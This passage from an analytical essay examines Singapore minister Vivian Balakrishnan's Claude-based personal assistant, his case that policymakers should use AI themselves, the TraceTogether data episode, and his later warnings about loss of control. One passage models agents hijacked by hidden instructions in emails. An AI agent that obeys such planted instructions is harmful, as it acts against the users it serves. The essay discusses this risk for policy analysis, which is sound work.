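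Kenneth Tiong, a member of parliament, asked how Singapore would secure access to the most advanced models and, if it did not need them, how far behind it could acceptably be. MDDI (2026) answered on 7 July that these models help with specific uses, such as advanced research and cybersecurity, but that capable models are already available for most purposes. The ministry said Singapore would work with several suppliers and make the best use of the models it could still access, but it did not specify an acceptable lag.

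Its reasoning suits the assistant quite well, because recalling facts and drafting briefings does not require the strongest model. However, Balakrishnan has only one supplier, Anthropic, and uses its software kit to run the agent. If he lost access to Claude, he would still have the archive, the facts and the wiki on his own machines, but he would need to connect another model to them.

The first commenter under his document asked about doing that with a local model such as SEA-LION, which was developed in Singapore. Another commenter, seefood, made what he called an "uneducated guess" that local models could probably answer questions from the memory, but that most could not take in enough text at once to build it.

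## The case for policymakers who use AI themselves, May to October 2026

When Balakrishnan described his assistant to the engineers on 16 May, he was also arguing that people in authority should work with AI themselves. He gave his conclusions first and then told the story of the assistant, which left some of the steps between them unstated. Put in order, the argument in Balakrishnan's speech has four premises:

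1. A leader can hand calculation, memory and the spreading of knowledge to a machine, but cannot outsource personal understanding. A leader can delegate work, but not accountability.
2. AI creates its real value in particular jobs, when the people who know the work change how they do it.
3. The barriers to doing this have collapsed, because the tools already exist and an amateur can assemble them.
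4. People learn best by doing. Headlines and summaries are not enough.

He concluded that everyone should start experimenting, and made a stronger claim about policymakers: "you cannot govern a technology that you have only been briefed on". He told the audience that Claude had come up with the line. That is slightly ironic for a line about understanding things for yourself, but politicians have always borrowed lines from speechwriters. The bigger problem is that "cannot" claims more than the premises support.

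He took the second premise from a letter to the Financial Times by Neil Lawrence, the DeepMind Professor of Machine Learning at Cambridge. Lawrence's hypothesis is that AI's value arises at ground level, "workflow by workflow", whereas most talk about AI concerns models, data centres and government rules. Balakrishnan's examples were teachers, lawyers, technicians, managers, doctors and "even ministers". The hypothesis is a good reason for a foreign minister to use AI to prepare for meetings, but it doesn't show that he will then regulate AI any better.

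The claim about governing therefore rests on the first and fourth premises, that accountability requires understanding and that using AI produces understanding. But the understanding gained from use may not be the kind that accountability requires. Ministers regulate airlines without flying planes, and few people would insist that a health minister be able to perform cataract surgery.

### His doubts about LLMs

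Lim's report of the speech led with Balakrishnan's caution about LLMs, whose limits took up a good part of the speech. Balakrishnan said that the big AI companies are in effect subsidizing users for now, but that tokens are still not cheap, computing power is scarce, electricity prices have risen, and wars make matters worse. This weakens his third premise. A Raspberry Pi will stay cheap, but Claude writes the answers, and some of the old barrier would return if Anthropic raised its prices sharply.

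It has become much easier to assemble an AI agent than to judge whether it is safe. Balakrishnan checks code before he approves it, but most people who follow his advice to experiment will be unable to do so. In November, Singapore's authorities warned the public about personal AI agents, saying "you cannot treat them like human assistants", according to CNA's *Singapore authorities warn of privacy, security risks from personal AI agents* (2026).

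He also warned against using an LLM for every step of every problem. He still sees a place for deterministic systems, which always give the same output for the same input, and for expert systems, which apply rules that specialists have written. In the long run he expects a neurosymbolic system, which combines a neural network with explicit rules.

Suppose an agent manages a minister's diary, and someone emails to move Tuesday's meeting to "just after the plenary". A neural network, which learns patterns from examples, is good at turning a loose phrase like that into a date and time. It may still misread the email, but an ordinary program can then check the result against the calendar and reject any overlap, using a rule that anyone can read.

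Balakrishnan expressed some sympathy for the view of Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks who thinks LLMs are useful but work differently from natural intelligence. However, LeCun wants to address this with a neural network that learns to predict how the world behaves, not with a set of explicit rules, so Balakrishnan shares his criticism more than his solution. Balakrishnan also suspected that the brain uses fewer layers of computation than many LLMs do. That comparison is shaky because signals in the brain pass through the same circuits repeatedly, which a count of layers doesn't capture.

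### Deployment before frontier models

He concluded that governments should aim to give everyone access to these tools. He cited Deputy Prime Minister Gan's view that Singapore is unlikely to lead in developing models but can lead in deploying them at scale. He wanted this to happen from the ground up and praised the conference as an example, since volunteers had organised it in under three months alongside their day jobs.

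The policy was already in place before Balakrishnan had learned much from his AI assistant, which had been running for about two weeks when he spoke at a Korea-Singapore AI summit on 2 March. In that speech, *Remarks by Minister for Foreign Affairs Dr Vivian Balakrishnan* (2026), he said that both countries' advantage lay in using AI widely and responsibly across society, and not necessarily in building the largest or latest models.

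The policy does make his argument more persuasive for Singapore than for the United States. A government that mainly deploys other people's models has to decide which files an agent may open, who approves its actions, and what happens when a supplier changes the product. Somebody who has run an agent for three months has faced all these questions.

### What a user learns, and what he doesn't

Balakrishnan's experience shows some of what daily use teaches. He has learned that an agent costs money each time it runs, that an update can break a customised installation, and that someone must decide whether to approve a command. A user who knows a subject well will also catch some of the errors that don't show up in a polished demonstration. A briefing could mention all of this, but a minister who has spent an evening on a failed update is more likely to remember it when an official proposes installing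 agents in every hospital.

Personal use is a poor guide to rare failures. Say that one in every 10,000 emails contains a hidden instruction that succeeds in hijacking an agent, and that each user's agent reads 20 emails a day. Over three months, one user's agent reads about 1,800 emails, and the chance that he sees no hijacking at all is

$$\left(1-\frac{1}{10{,}000}\right)^{1800}\approx 0.84$$

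The regulator would probably conclude that his agent was safe. But in a country with a million such users, the agents would read 20 million emails a day, and attackers would hijack about 2,000 agents daily. These numbers are invented, but the regulator has to worry about all the hijacked agents, and he needs incident reports and deliberate tests to find them because his own inbox will not help much.

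A policymaker who uses a briefing tool also learns almost nothing from it about whether a frontier model could help someone make a biological weapon, because finding out requires specialists and controlled tests. One person's use can't show how AI affects wages, schools or public trust, and it doesn't teach the law.

### An agent at question time

In the same speech, Balakrishnan said that he dreamed of having his agent answer supplementary questions in Parliament one day, but that he was unsure whether this would be legal. The remark was at least half a joke, but it is a useful test of his first premise.

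Members of Singapore's parliament submit their main questions in advance, so a minister can read out an answer officials have prepared. Members then ask supplementary questions on the spot, which show whether the minister understands the answer he has just read. A minister who let an AI agent answer these on its own would be outsourcing the part of the job that tests his understanding.

Balakrishnan said that LLMs are already useful for formulating answers to parliamentary questions. A milder version, in which an agent suggested a reply on his screen and he decided whether to say it, would avoid that problem. The agent would be doing what civil servants do when they pass a minister a note. He would need to know enough to reject a bad suggestion within a few seconds.

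The law on responsibility for AI agents is still developing. In *They can book trips and manage work projects*, an article for The Straits Times, Chesterman (2026) argued that existing law can deal with many of the mistakes agents make, and that the harder questions begin when delegation turns into loss of control. On 4 November, Jasmin Lau, a senior minister of state, told Parliament that the government was working with industry, regulators and foreign partners on safeguards and standards for agents, according to AsiaOne's *Who answers for AI agents?* (2026). A minister's answer to Parliament is a simpler case, because the minister is responsible for it whoever drafted it, as Balakrishnan had learned five years earlier.

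### TraceTogether

Singapore introduced TraceTogether during the Covid-19 pandemic, while Balakrishnan ran the Smart Nation programme. Phones and tokens exchanged Bluetooth signals and recorded which devices had been nearby, so officials could find people who had been close to a patient. Mothership (2021) reported that the government published the code as a privacy measure. Balakrishnan and other ministers assured the public that the data would be used only for contact tracing.

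The assurance was wrong. On 4 January 2021 an MP asked whether the police could use the data. In *Oral Reply to Parliamentary Question on Whether TraceTogether Data will be Used* (2021), Desmond Tan answered for the home affairs ministry that the Criminal Procedure Code allowed the police to obtain any data, including this data, for a criminal investigation. Section 20 of the code lets an officer order a person who can access data on a computer to hand over a copy.

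The next day, in *Clarification on the Usage of TraceTogether Data*, Balakrishnan (2021) explained the system's purpose, its privacy protections and the law to Parliament. He said he "had not thought of the CPC [Criminal Procedure Code] when I spoke earlier", according to Asia Law Network's *Why is everyone suddenly buzzing about TraceTogether?*. Malay Mail (2021) reported that police had used the data once, in a murder investigation. Three days later the government acknowledged "our error" in *Upcoming Legislative Provisions For Usage Of Data From Digital Contact Tracing Solutions* (2021) and promised a law to restrict police use to serious offences.

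Balakrishnan introduced the bill on 2 February and took full responsibility for the mistake. He told Parliament that perhaps he had been "so enamoured by what I thought was the ingenuity and brilliance of this" that it blindsided him (Malay Mail, 2021).

The timing made the mistake worse, because many people had joined only weeks before they learned about the police powers. The government had linked the next stage of reopening to a participation rate of at least 70%. Pritam Singh, the leader of the opposition, told Parliament that the rate was around 50% in early December and reportedly passed 70% on 21 December. He added that some Singaporeans found it hard to believe the minister had not considered the code.

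Balakrishnan's technical account was sound. Mothership (2021) reported that in the February debate he still called the system "fundamentally privacy-protecting by design" and pointed out that it collected no GPS or movement data. But the design only limited what the system collected. The law determined who could demand the data afterwards, and his understanding of the technology did not prompt him to ask about that. By his own account, his admiration for the technology may have distracted him.

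That explanation probably blames his enthusiasm too much. In a speech published by the Workers' Party (2021), opposition MP Sylvia Lim pointed out that several ministers had given the same blanket assurance since at least mid-2020, and asked why nobody in the government had corrected it in all those months. Ministers with no known interest in programming made the same mistake, so the government needed a lawyer to check the promise before anyone made it.

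Balakrishnan made a similar mistake in April 2026 when he gave an assurance that no document content left his assistant's network. That mistake is harder to excuse as a gap in legal knowledge because he had assembled the system himself.

### The best reply on his behalf

Balakrishnan could answer that he said a briefing was not enough, not that using AI was sufficient. TraceTogether is consistent with that claim. A minister needs legal advice as well as practical experience.

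He could also say that the comparison with airlines doesn't suit AI. Aviation has settled standards, independent accident investigators and decades of records, so a minister can usually trust what the experts tell him. AI changes within months, its experts disagree, and some of the people who brief ministers also sell the product. A minister who uses the tools has some chance of noticing that a briefing is out of date or exaggerated. This takes a few evenings, so it is worth doing even if the benefit is modest.

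This is a good defence of the weaker claim that policymakers who use AI will ask better questions about it. But the speech offers little evidence even for that. It gives no example of an AI policy decision that Balakrishnan made differently because of his assistant, though he would be well placed to give one.

### Ministerial pay and compulsory courses

The speech impressed Luis Garicano, a professor at the London School of Economics. "Countries get the cabinets they pay for," he wrote on X, Business Today reported. By his figures, Singapore pays its foreign minister about S$1.1 million a year (roughly US$800,000), a salary pegged to 60% of the median income of the country's 1,000 highest earners. Britain's foreign secretary earns about £165,000, and a Spanish minister about €85,000. He argued that Spain therefore gets "a party loyalist who has never run anything" instead of a surgeon who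 has run hospitals.

Balakrishnan took up programming as a student, some two decades before he entered parliament, so high pay does not explain it, though it may well help to persuade a hospital chief executive to enter politics. Three countries and one unusual minister are also weak evidence for a general rule. Pedro Duque, Spain's science minister from 2018 to 2021, was an aerospace engineer and astronaut who had managed a satellite company.

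Garicano also wrote that the speech "shows deep understanding of AI". Claude generated the first version of the presentation, so the assistant Balakrishnan built is better evidence of what he understands. It shows that he is a capable amateur with good judgement about tools, which is still much more expertise than most cabinets have.

A government cannot rely on finding ministers like Balakrishnan, so training matters more for most officials. Singapore has a compulsory AI literacy course for them. A course can cover what tinkering leaves out, such as data law and the rules for classified material, and it reaches people who would never tinker on their own. But, as Balakrishnan complained, people can finish it without having to make anything work. Officials can easily combine the two approaches, and most of Singapore's public officers have already tried the government's own chatbot.

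The government as an institution is also learning by doing. In October it was running trials to learn how to use agents responsibly, according to CNA's *Singapore government running trials to understand how to implement AI agents responsibly* (2026). A trial can include many users, record the failures and share the results with people who did not take part, things that one minister's experiment does not do well.

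Members of parliament can also learn by questioning ministers. Teo (2026), in *Opening Speech by Minister Josephine Teo at the International Scientific Exchange*, said that members had recently asked what Anthropic's Mythos model meant for critical infrastructure. She expected them to "acquire the language to ask deeper questions". That ability is most of what Balakrishnan wants policymakers to gain from hands-on use, and members can develop it without building AI tools themselves.

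### The October speeches

By the autumn Balakrishnan was talking less about what one person could build with AI and more about the risk that governments might fail to control it. In a July interview he had called AI the biggest technological change of our lifetime and worried that a divided world was becoming less able to deal with its dangers, according to the *Transcript of Minister for Foreign Affairs Dr Vivian Balakrishnan's interview* (2026) from Singapore's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. IANS's *Singapore urges UN convention on AI risks* (2026) reported that he called for talks on a United Nations convention on AI in late September.

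On 7 October Balakrishnan told the Milken Institute Asia Summit, an investment conference in Singapore, that anyone who claims "absolute control over my autonomous agent" obviously doesn't know what he is talking about. "So loss of control is a real threat," he said, according to Reuters' *Existential threats join bubble fears as AI mood sobers at Singapore forums* (2026). He also said there was a "very real" risk that states and other groups would use AI to develop chemical, biological or other weapons of mass destruction.

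Eight days later, at Singapore International Cyber Week, he proposed "a new compact between governments, technology companies and the wider international community". According to Chee (2026), in *Rules governing tech can't be monopolised by a handful of powerful states*, Balakrishnan argued that a few companies control the most advanced AI, and that their executives' decisions about access and safeguards affect countries that have no say in them. He said small and developing states should help to write the rules, and warned that AI could escalate a war faster than people can intervene.

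Balakrishnan compared the technology companies with the British and Dutch East India Companies, which raised armies, negotiated treaties and governed territory. The British company played a central role in founding Singapore as a free port. He said he hoped today's companies were not the same.

The compact would begin with a "shared, unvarnished, bald assessment of the risks". That is a briefing, though a more honest one than governments usually get, and in his May speech Balakrishnan called that kind of knowledge inadequate. On the dangers of frontier models, his October position seems closer to the truth, because a minister cannot discover those dangers at home and depends on companies and independent testers.

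The foreign ministry does not appear to have published a transcript of either October speech, and nothing in the press reports suggests that he tied his warnings to his own use of AI. When he said "my autonomous agent", he was voicing an imagined person's boast.

He had expressed similar views, including his fears about autonomous systems, more than four years before he built the assistant. Singapore's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Transcript of Minister for Foreign Affairs Dr Vivian Balakrishnan's Participation* (2021) records a talk he gave in July 2021 to a summit held by the US National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence. He said that a spreadsheet still obeys its user's instructions, but a person who works with AI is "a coach to the system", and a coach wants the student to become better than he is. He warned that a system that chooses its own methods need not share human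 values, and that armed forces would eventually remove human control of autonomous weapons. He called for a UN convention on AI and wanted schools and households to have the best tools. He did not argue that leaders should use AI themselves until 2026, after he had built the assistant.
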